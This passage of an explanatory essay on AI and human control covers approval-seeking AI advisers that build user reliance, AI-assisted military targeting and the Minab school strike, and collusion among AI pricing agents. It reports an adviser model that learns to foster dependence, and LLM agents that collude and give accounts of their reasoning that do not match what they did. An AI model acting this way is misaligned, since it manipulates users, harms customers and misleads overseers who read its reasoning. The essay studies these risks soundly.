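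0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is less than the cost of 0.1. With 16 rounds the return is about 0.102. So the best policy for the adviser is to answer plainly in sessions of 15 rounds and to start by building reliance in sessions of 16. If nothing ever resets, it pays to build reliance for the first 64 rounds and answer plainly from then on. Nobody has to design the system to seek influence. It is enough that something optimises it for approval over a long enough period.

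In the model, checking each message achieves little because no single message does much harm. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, and a fixed limit on its influence restricts how much control the user can lose from then on. However, wiping the memory makes the adviser less useful, and limiting its influence can keep the user from following good advice. Neither safeguard can undo what she has already done on the adviser's recommendation or restore skills she has stopped practising.

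The figure of 16 rounds comes from numbers chosen for the example and is not a prediction about any real chatbot. Nobody has directly measured whether approval rises with reliance, as the model assumes. The model also assumes a patient adviser. In the example, an adviser that discounts later approval by more than about 9 per cent a round never builds reliance. A company that trains its assistant on ratings of single conversations is closer to that impatient adviser, but its assistant might still build reliance. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential got better ratings straight away, and if messages that build reliance also please people immediately, even an impatient adviser will send them.

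Oberman leaves out people who listen to advice and then form their own plan, as many sensible people do. He also keeps the user's goals fixed. The woman in his model loses control because she acts on her own goals less and less often, whereas the persuasion experiments are about changes in the goals themselves.

### Reasonable deference, and what users say they gain

Letting someone else decide can be a sound choice. Children defer to parents and patients defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues don't count either group as disempowered unless deferring leads to a false belief, a judgement that isn't their own, or an act that conflicts with their values. They take the same view of lost skills. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now that phones give directions, but few people have less control over their lives as a result. Losing a skill matters if the person needed it to see their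 situation accurately or to act on their values. By this test, forgetting how to format a letter is harmless, but forgetting how to work out what to say to an angry sister may not be, because people often discover what they think while looking for the words.

People also seem to want limits on what they hand over. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks. Many would let an agent do much of the work but wanted to oversee it or have the final say. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental or physical health. The respondents were considering imagined situations, and the survey's communication tasks may be more routine than a message to a lover. Even so, their relative ease with delegating communication is striking, because the regrets that Sharma and colleagues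 found were mostly about messages.

Many regular users say that AI has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used video diaries and interviews in homes and offices to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants most often reported a greater sense of agency, meaning the ability to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore thought that better emails had won her respect from male colleagues and higher pay. A father said he could now judge whether the specialists treating his autistic son knew their subject. One business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult.

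This study, which Google paid for, records how people feel, and the researchers chose its small group of participants because they used AI heavily. People can misjudge how AI affects them, like the programmers who felt faster while AI was slowing them down. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of longer AI use, and neither found a lasting benefit to users' well-being. The participants had doubts too. One American caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

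The reported gains are hard to separate from the reported harms. Beacock and colleagues found the largest gains among people who had unstable lives and little support. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential, and more signs of actual disempowerment, among people in a crisis. One woman in the interviews had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends. She called the chatbot her "big sister" and said it had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Someone who read only the transcripts might well have rated her conversations severe. She counts them among the best things that have happened to her, and she may be right. A researcher would have to find out what the partner and the manager had done, and ask her again in a few years, to know whether the AI strengthened or replaced her judgement.

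The participants felt more capable in their own lives, but generally did not feel any more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. A German actor who used a chatbot daily said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it."

### The four questions

People who ask an AI assistant what to do usually start with their own aim, but experiments show that an AI can change what people believe and want. It is uncertain how often ordinary assistants do this, and visible signs of distorted beliefs or actions appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The assistant supplies many of the options, as verdicts, scripts and shortlists, and the company that trains it influences which ones it offers. A person can stop any time before she presses send, unless she has come to believe something false and sees no reason to stop. Most users seem content with the overall result, and many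 feel better off. They can cancel a restaurant booking more easily than they can take back a message that ended a relationship. Nobody has followed users long enough to know whether they can easily give up the habit of asking.

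## Military targeting with AI recommendations and human approval

An officer who doubts a target proposed by software can, at least formally, refuse to strike it, and armed forces cite that power when they say people remain in control. AI leaves the officer's approval in place, but it changes how many targets need approval, how fast they arrive and what evidence comes with them.

### From data to strike

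The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces it to a 2017 project that sorted drone footage. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Officers can ask for possible targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The software picks the unit best placed to strike and proposes a weapon and a line of attack, which a commander can accept with a click. After the strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

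Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

People can intervene at every step between the data and the strike.

| Step | What happens | How a person can change the result |
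|---|---|---|
| Data | Analysts and sensors record what is at a location | Correct an old or mistaken record |
| Ranking | Software sorts possible targets | Change the criteria, or the score a target needs to make the list |
| Recommendation | Software proposes a target, a unit and a weapon | Ask for other options or for the raw evidence |
| Approval | An officer accepts or refuses | Refuse, or delay the strike for a new check |
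| Strike | A unit fires | Call it off, if the weapon and the time allow |

The approving officer sees only what earlier steps let through, so whoever controls those steps has agenda control, the power to decide which options the officer considers. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the same problem among recruiters and loan officers.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows how much the steps before human approval can matter. While American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat, on his way home from an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the case and notes that the US military rejected Barakat's claim. The commander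 decided to attack, but he might not have known about the vehicle without the software.

### Lavender in Gaza

Public argument about hurried approvals began in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. Fortune could not verify the claims.

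Early in the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the machine's lists without checking why it had chosen someone, according to Abraham (quoted in Longreads, 2024). One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

If these figures were right and the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. One officer could have gone through all the names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. But checking each target's sex would have missed most of these errors, even if the officer had spent an hour on each check, because it doesn't show whether a man is a militant.

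The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). In its published response, the military also said that it attacked only military targets and followed the rules on proportionality.

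The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a database that combines intelligence about people can also produce a list of them. They disagree about whether officers treated being on that list as grounds for killing someone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't settle this without access to the systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

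### When approval becomes nominal

An officer reviewing recommendations throughout an eight-hour shift would have 24 minutes for each if 20 arrived, just under 5 minutes if 100 arrived, and 28.8 seconds if 1,000 arrived. The last figure is not much longer than the time the Lavender source said he spent on each recommendation.

If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the officer can check at most 40 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. If 1,000 arrive, that is 4 per cent of them. She still has to approve or refuse the other 960, and she can do so only by trusting whoever or whatever proposed them. In general, if a check takes m minutes and N recommendations arrive, the share she can check is at most 480/(m × N), or all of them if that exceeds 1.

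The time an officer needs to review a target properly depends on what she has to check. Half a minute may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher in an empty desert, but not to find out who uses a building. I think approval becomes nominal when she has too little time to find the kind of mistake that would give her a reason to refuse. She also needs good information, because if all she has is one out-of-date file, she can't do much better in an afternoon than in 30 seconds.

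It is hard to tell from the outside whether officers check the recommendations they approve, since an officer who has accepted 500 in a row may have received 500 good ones. An army could find out by mixing in a few false targets, with safeguards to prevent a real strike, and counting how many the officers rejected. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

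The war with Iran shows how many targets a modern campaign can involve. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites defence officials as saying that the military used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days.

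These totals show that careful review would have been feasible. Giving 24 minutes to each of 1,000 targets takes 400 hours, which is one eight-hour shift for 50 officers. A military that can fire at 1,000 targets in a day can presumably find 50 people to check them, so a shortage of review time is partly a staffing decision. The totals don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once and some of the work was years old.

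### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the number at 182.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016, satellite images showed that the school had its own entrance and was fenced off from the base. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

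People had at least two more chances to catch the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that a fixed site like this one would probably have come from a list that the US military had compiled over decades, with scrutiny from military lawyers. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but nobody has established whether they did.

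The second chance was a warning from the targeting platform. CNN reported in July that the platform had flagged some Iranian records as old and in need of review, and that senior commanders had approved strikes anyway. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026) relays in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached all the others.

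Accounts of AI's part in the error have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In the autumn, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with faulty intelligence and old images. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

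All this comes from anonymous officials. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the full report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. There is no public evidence that an AI system chose the school by itself. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but those reports don't show that the school was one of them.

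### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves compared with other evidence. It can lead someone to accept a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alarm. For example, a driver might stop checking the mirror once the car has a blind-spot light.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on automation bias in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. So a short introductory course might make officers worse at spotting errors than no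 course. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and trained officers in combat may behave differently.

The staff who expected Maven to flag old data seem to have made the second kind of mistake, treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that the record was sound. The commanders in CNN's account went ahead despite a machine's warning. Both accounts could be true, because different people were using different systems, but they call for different remedies. Better training might help staff who misunderstand what the software checks. It would do little to restrain a commander who understands the warning but is in a hurry, and only someone with the authority to stop the strike could hold that commander back.

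The harm this bias does depends on how accurate the software is. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. At those rates, an analyst who deferred to the software would usually have done worse than one who ignored it. The technology has probably improved since then, which would make deference more reasonable. It would also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because an officer who saw one bad recommendation in a thousand would get very little practice at refusing.

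### A test for meaningful human control

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for *meaningful human control* that requires more than a signature. The system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an act. The act must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace both conditions to a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

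The presence of children is one of the strongest possible reasons not to bomb a building. In Minab, an analyst had noticed that the site had changed, but the note stayed in a separate system and did not affect the target list. If these reports are right, the process failed the first condition years before anyone approved the strike, and it would have failed even without AI.

The second condition is harder to apply. If commanders knew that the records were old and went ahead, the strike resulted from a decision by people who understood the risk. If the people who approved the target believed that Maven had checked the data, they misunderstood the system, and the condition fails for them. Investigators would have to find out what each person knew, which is one reason it matters whether the Pentagon publishes its report.

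Human approval of each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass the test. An automatic defence that shoots down incoming missiles could pass without it if its designers and operators understood it well and it reliably held fire near airliners. I think this is right, but the test doesn't specify whose reasons count. A commander's wish to destroy missile sites before they can fire is also a human reason, and a fast system responds to it very well.

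### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

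The imaginary officer with 1,000 recommendations is in this position. If one of the recommended targets turns out to be a school, her name is on the approval. Someone else set her workload and wrote the record she relied on, but it would be easy to say that a human made the decision and got it wrong. A rule that a person must approve every strike may then do more to provide someone to blame than to prevent errors.

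It is less clear that Elish's idea fits Minab. Officials did blame human error early on, as her idea would suggest. But CNN's sources blame senior commanders, who could have waited for the records to be updated, and it isn't unfair to blame people who had that much control. Blaming the technology instead could also be a mistake. Winner worried that talk of runaway technology gives powerful people an excuse, and a commander who ignored a warning could use "over-reliance on AI" as one.

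### The case that commanders are in control

A defender of the amplification thesis can make a good case from Minab. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which officials told Bloomberg left less time to finalise targets. The defence secretary had ordered cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one before officials restored a few posts. People made all of these choices, and people would also have set the score at which a name entered a list like Lavender's. On this view, AI let a government fight the fast war it wanted, and slower software would not have made it more careful.

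AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it is good at comparing satellite images and searching public information. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. After the attack, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. An army could use AI to look for reasons not to strike as readily as it uses AI to find targets, and if it did both, it wouldn't have to be less careful to act faster.

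Much of this is persuasive, but a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Suppose that without AI an army strikes 200 targets a day and makes 8 mistakes, an error rate of 4 per cent. If AI halves the rate to 2 per cent but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, the army makes 20 mistakes a day. Albergotti concedes that automation could in the worst case produce deadly errors at scale. One could reply that the daily figure is the wrong measure if the faster campaign ends the war sooner, but whether it does depends on the war.

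There is not yet good evidence that AI has made targeting safer in practice. Maven reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi found in an analysis for Airwars that civilian harm there increased afterward. The increase alone doesn't show that the software was responsible, since a campaign can intensify for other reasons.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* disputes the idea that AI only speeds up human decisions. It argues that with earlier weapons, a person had usually decided what to hit before the machine did anything, whereas AI now helps to reach that judgement. It questions whether current human oversight can work at machine speed, and calls on allied governments to agree in advance which judgements must stay with people. That seems more useful than adding another approval step, though governments will find it hard to slow down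 if they expect their enemies to speed up.

### American policy and the UN talks

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of approvals per officer. Because it covers weapons, it gives little guidance on software that recommends a target for an ordinary missile. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the forces that fought Iran, says that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 told Congress that such approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

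Use of Maven is growing. About 5,500 Marines used it in one month last summer, and since October every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get access. Terrill reports that the Marines also now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually.

Diplomats have discussed meaningful human control at UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, a year after the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase. Liu and Xu report that the idea has broad support but no agreed definition, and that it is not yet part of international humanitarian law. The United States has objected that the term is subjective and ambiguous. States gave the UN expert group until 2026 to propose elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven or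 Lavender, because a person formally approves the strikes that each system recommends.

### The four questions

Political leaders and commanders set the aim in Iran, and nothing suggests that it came from AI. Their options depended on analysts' records, some of them ten years out of date, and on software that ranked and recommended targets. People could have stopped the strike on the school when they reviewed the list or saw the warnings, but they were in a hurry, and some of them may have thought the software had already checked the target. The strike killed children in Minab, and that cannot be undone. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, while the US government maintains that it does not target civilians.

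## Pricing software and prices that no seller chose

A shopkeeper who lets software set her prices may never look at most of them, whereas an officer who approves a strike at least knows that there is a target. As long as her profits rise, she has little reason to look. She has individual control, because she asked for more profit and got it. But when her rivals use similar software, prices can settle above the level that competition would produce, without any agreement between the owners. Unlike the accountants who all sent 25 letters and ended up where they had started, sellers who all use pricing software can end up richer at their customers' expense, so they have no reason to want a rule against it.

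### Why a fast rival keeps prices high

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each can charge a high price or a low one. The table shows what one shop earns per day.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges the high price | 10 | 3 |
| Shop charges the low price | 12 | 6 |

If the shops could choose only once, each would do better with the low price whatever the other did. It would earn 12 instead of 10 if the other chose the high price, and 6 instead of 3 if the other chose the low price. Both would therefore choose the low price and earn 6, and customers would get cheap kettles. Economists call this the competitive outcome.

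If both shops charge the high price and can change it at any time, a shop that undercuts gains 2 a day until its rival reacts. That gain totals 60 if the rival takes thirty days to notice, but about 0.014 if the rival's software reacts in ten minutes. Once the rival matches the cut, both shops earn 6 a day, so the undercutter earns 4 a day less than it did before the cut. To outweigh the gain from undercutting, a price war has to last more than 15 days if the rival took thirty days to react, but just over five minutes if it took ten minutes.

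Faster reaction can make high prices stable even for an impatient seller. Let d be the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's, where a period is the time the rival takes to react. If the rival responds to a cut by charging the low price forever, keeping the high price pays when

10/(1 − d) ≥ 12 + 6d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. A seller who may soon close down, and counts next month's profit at only 30 per cent of this month's, will undercut a rival who takes a month to react. If the rival reacts in a day, the relevant weight is 0.3^(1/30), or about 0.96, and the same seller keeps the high price.

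Speed doesn't explain how the shops reach the high price. If both charge the low price, a shop that raises its price alone earns 3 instead of 6, so low prices can be stable too. But speed makes a higher price cheap to try, because a shop that raises its price for ten minutes to see whether its rival follows risks losing about 0.02.

Sellers can keep prices high without software or an agreement. They can watch each other's signs across a road, and each holds its price because it expects the others to punish a cut. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Competition authorities have mostly tolerated it, partly because they thought people would rarely manage it. In early laboratory experiments, two human sellers often colluded this way, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did.

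### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Older pricing software followed rules that a person had written, such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that worked out their own rules. They put two of these programs in a simulated market and gave them no information about it and no way to communicate.

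The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each could choose among 15 prices and remember the two prices from the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 scores in all, and after each period it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

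In the main experiment, α, the weight on new experience, was 0.15, and δ, the weight on the future, was 0.95. The programs picked prices at random at first, then more and more often picked the price with the highest score. Because the formula includes the next situation, a price that earns a lot today but starts a price war ends up with a low score.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the competitive level, to 100 per cent, the level a single owner of both firms could reach. The programs' profits averaged between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how the programs learned, and 85 per cent in the main experiment. For the two kettle shops, 85 per cent would be a profit of 9.40 a day.

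High prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly trained programs might overcharge by mistake. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. Its rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases prices were back to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price lost more from the cut than it gained. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, or made them give much less weight to future profits, profits fell most of the way to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices up.

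The programs also colluded with more competitors than the early experiments with people would suggest. Profits were still at 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. But with typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to finish learning, or roughly eight years at five minutes per period, although they began to raise prices much earlier. They also learned strategies specific to their partner. When the researchers paired each program with an unfamiliar one, profits fell from 85 to about 20 per cent before recovering.

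### Petrol stations in Germany

The first evidence from a real market came from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. For *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. They had no record of which stations used software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed sharply within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

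An ambitious manager might buy pricing software and also raise margins in other ways. To isolate the software's effect, Assad and colleagues predicted whether a station would adopt it from the share of the brand's stations that had, since a decision at headquarters shouldn't depend on one manager. In their 2021 draft, adoption raised a station's margin by about 9 per cent, but stations with no competitor in their postcode gained nothing. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, those stations should have gained too.

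In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the pricing software, but rose by about 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which fits the idea that the software had to learn. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

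The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier working paper by Assad put the increase at 28 per cent rather than 38. The researchers did not observe the software in use, and they knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively.

A rule meant to help drivers may have made it easier for petrol stations to match each other's prices. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find the cheapest petrol nearby. The government introduced the rule partly because it was worried about tacit collusion. But when prices are public within moments, a rival's software can detect a cut about as soon as customers can.

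### Language models as price-setters

Many economists doubted that programs like those of Calvano and colleagues would matter in practice, because such programs took so long to train and competitors could exploit them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, come already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the simulation with two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each period, an agent received both sellers' past prices, its own past sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It had no information that its rival was a computer.

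The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit. They also either told it to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" or reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times, for 300 periods each time, which would last 25 hours at five minutes per period. Prices ended up above the competitive level in both versions, but they were much higher with the warning about profitability, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

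A manager could easily write the first instruction without thinking about collusion. When the researchers questioned the agents who received it, the agents already knew that lower prices sell more. The reminder must therefore have worked by drawing their attention to undercutting, not by telling them something new.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes affected their behaviour. They rewound a run, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so notes about avoiding a price war were part of the reason for the high prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report that the main results held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

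In a later experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), language-model firms with lasting memory divided several product markets between them without communicating directly. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that reading an agent's written reasoning isn't enough for a seller or regulator to catch collusion. The model that colluded most truthfully stated that it aimed to cooperate, but its account of how it reached its prices didn't match what it did. The model whose account matched its behaviour best still charged more than the competitive price.

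### Whether it would happen in a real market

The simulated sellers were nearly identical, but real sellers buy different software, know different things and have different plans. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences break up collusion. They used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and made them patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which the agents had to maximise profit.

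| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one based on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

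The results suggest that collusion between language models would be unlikely in a market with many varied sellers, but they are less reassuring about small markets. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, and a difference in model size hardly mattered because the smaller model followed the larger one's pricing. Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, while Keppo and colleagues did not, so the effect of variety probably depends on which agents are competing.

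Two other complications in real markets would make high prices harder to keep up. Calvano and colleagues point out that a rival may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and software that mistakes this for an attack could start a price war that nobody wanted. Software that predicts demand better might also find the moments when undercutting is most profitable.

The German study is the best evidence against these doubts because it found the effect in a real market with real costs. Its finding that margins rose only where both local rivals had adopted the software is also consistent with Keppo and colleagues. But it concerns software from 2017. Keppo and colleagues say that businesses have used language models to set prices too recently for large-scale studies of the effects, though Delta and other airlines have begun to use generative AI for pricing. For now, the danger seems most plausible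 where a few sellers can see each other's prices, as many petrol stations can.

### The case against RealPage

The best-known American dispute about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and had features designed to limit rent cuts. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to set rents for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in and around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

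In an article with the same title as their petrol study, Clark and Ershov (2023) compare this kind of arrangement to a wheel, with the software as the hub and its users as the spokes. The landlords don't need to speak to each other because each deals with the software. The kettle shops would be in a similar position if both sent their sales records to one consultant, who advised both to charge the high price.

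The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. In the settlement the department proposed that November, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, though it may still train its models on such data once they are at least 12 months old. It also has to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that the software will now accept its own recommendations automatically only if the user chooses this. A judge approved the deal in May 2026. RealPage paid the federal government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

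Critics thought the RealPage settlement was too weak. Stutz, Bradish and colleagues (2026) submitted critical comments for the American Antitrust Institute in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*. Common Dreams quotes the objection that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem.

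Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). North Carolina's own case was still going on when the federal settlement won approval.

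### Which software the law reaches

The critics' objection points to a gap in American antitrust law, which usually requires an agreement between competitors. Software that pools rivals' confidential data leaves evidence of cooperation, such as contracts and shared records. But when two shops' separate programs learn from public prices to match each other, the shops have made no agreement and there is no such evidence, even if customers end up paying just as much.

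The Justice Department now interprets "agreement" broadly enough that landlords can collude just by adopting shared software that uses their competitors' private data, even if they never make a deal with each other directly. Its proposed judgment of July 2026 against the property manager Willow Bridge would bar even the company's own software from using outsiders' confidential data or combining data from buildings with different owners. But it wouldn't forbid software that learns from publicly advertised rents.

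Courts disagree about how far the law goes even for shared software. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, a law firm analysis, describes a growing split between two federal appeals courts, one of which has revived claims against casino hotels in Atlantic City. States have started to pass their own laws. In the summer of 2026, New Jersey enacted the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act, which together regulate algorithmic rent-setting and *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to decide what each customer pays.

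Two sellers who rent the same language model fall in between. They share a supplier, as the landlords did, but neither sees the other's private data. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He expects a company to understand how its pricing technology works. Lee and Park's results suggest that companies that rely on a model's own explanation will find this hard.

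### Regaining control afterwards

About four years after the first lawsuits, the courts approved payments to renters and new limits on RealPage's software. This partly restored collective control, which was possible because there was a company to sue and a flow of data to stop. But the federal settlement doesn't lower anyone's rent, and landlords who can see each other's advertised rents may be able to keep them high without confidential data, just as the kettle shops can.

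If each seller's software learns alone, a court has no hub to shut down. In the German results, margins were no higher where only one of two stations had the software, which suggests that either station could undo the increase by giving it up. If the risk were purely structural, one participant's withdrawal would change little. However, a station that gave up its software would earn less, so somebody outside the market probably has to act.

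Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators adopt policies that keep a variety of algorithms in a market. They also found that language models respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, although a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction.

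A government could also limit how often the software changes prices. If each kettle shop had to keep its price for thirty days, undercutting would again earn 60 before the rival could respond. But shops would be slower to pass on lower costs, and some theory and laboratory evidence suggests that holding prices fixed can help sellers coordinate. Regulators would have to test such a rule in one market before relying on it elsewhere.

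### The four questions

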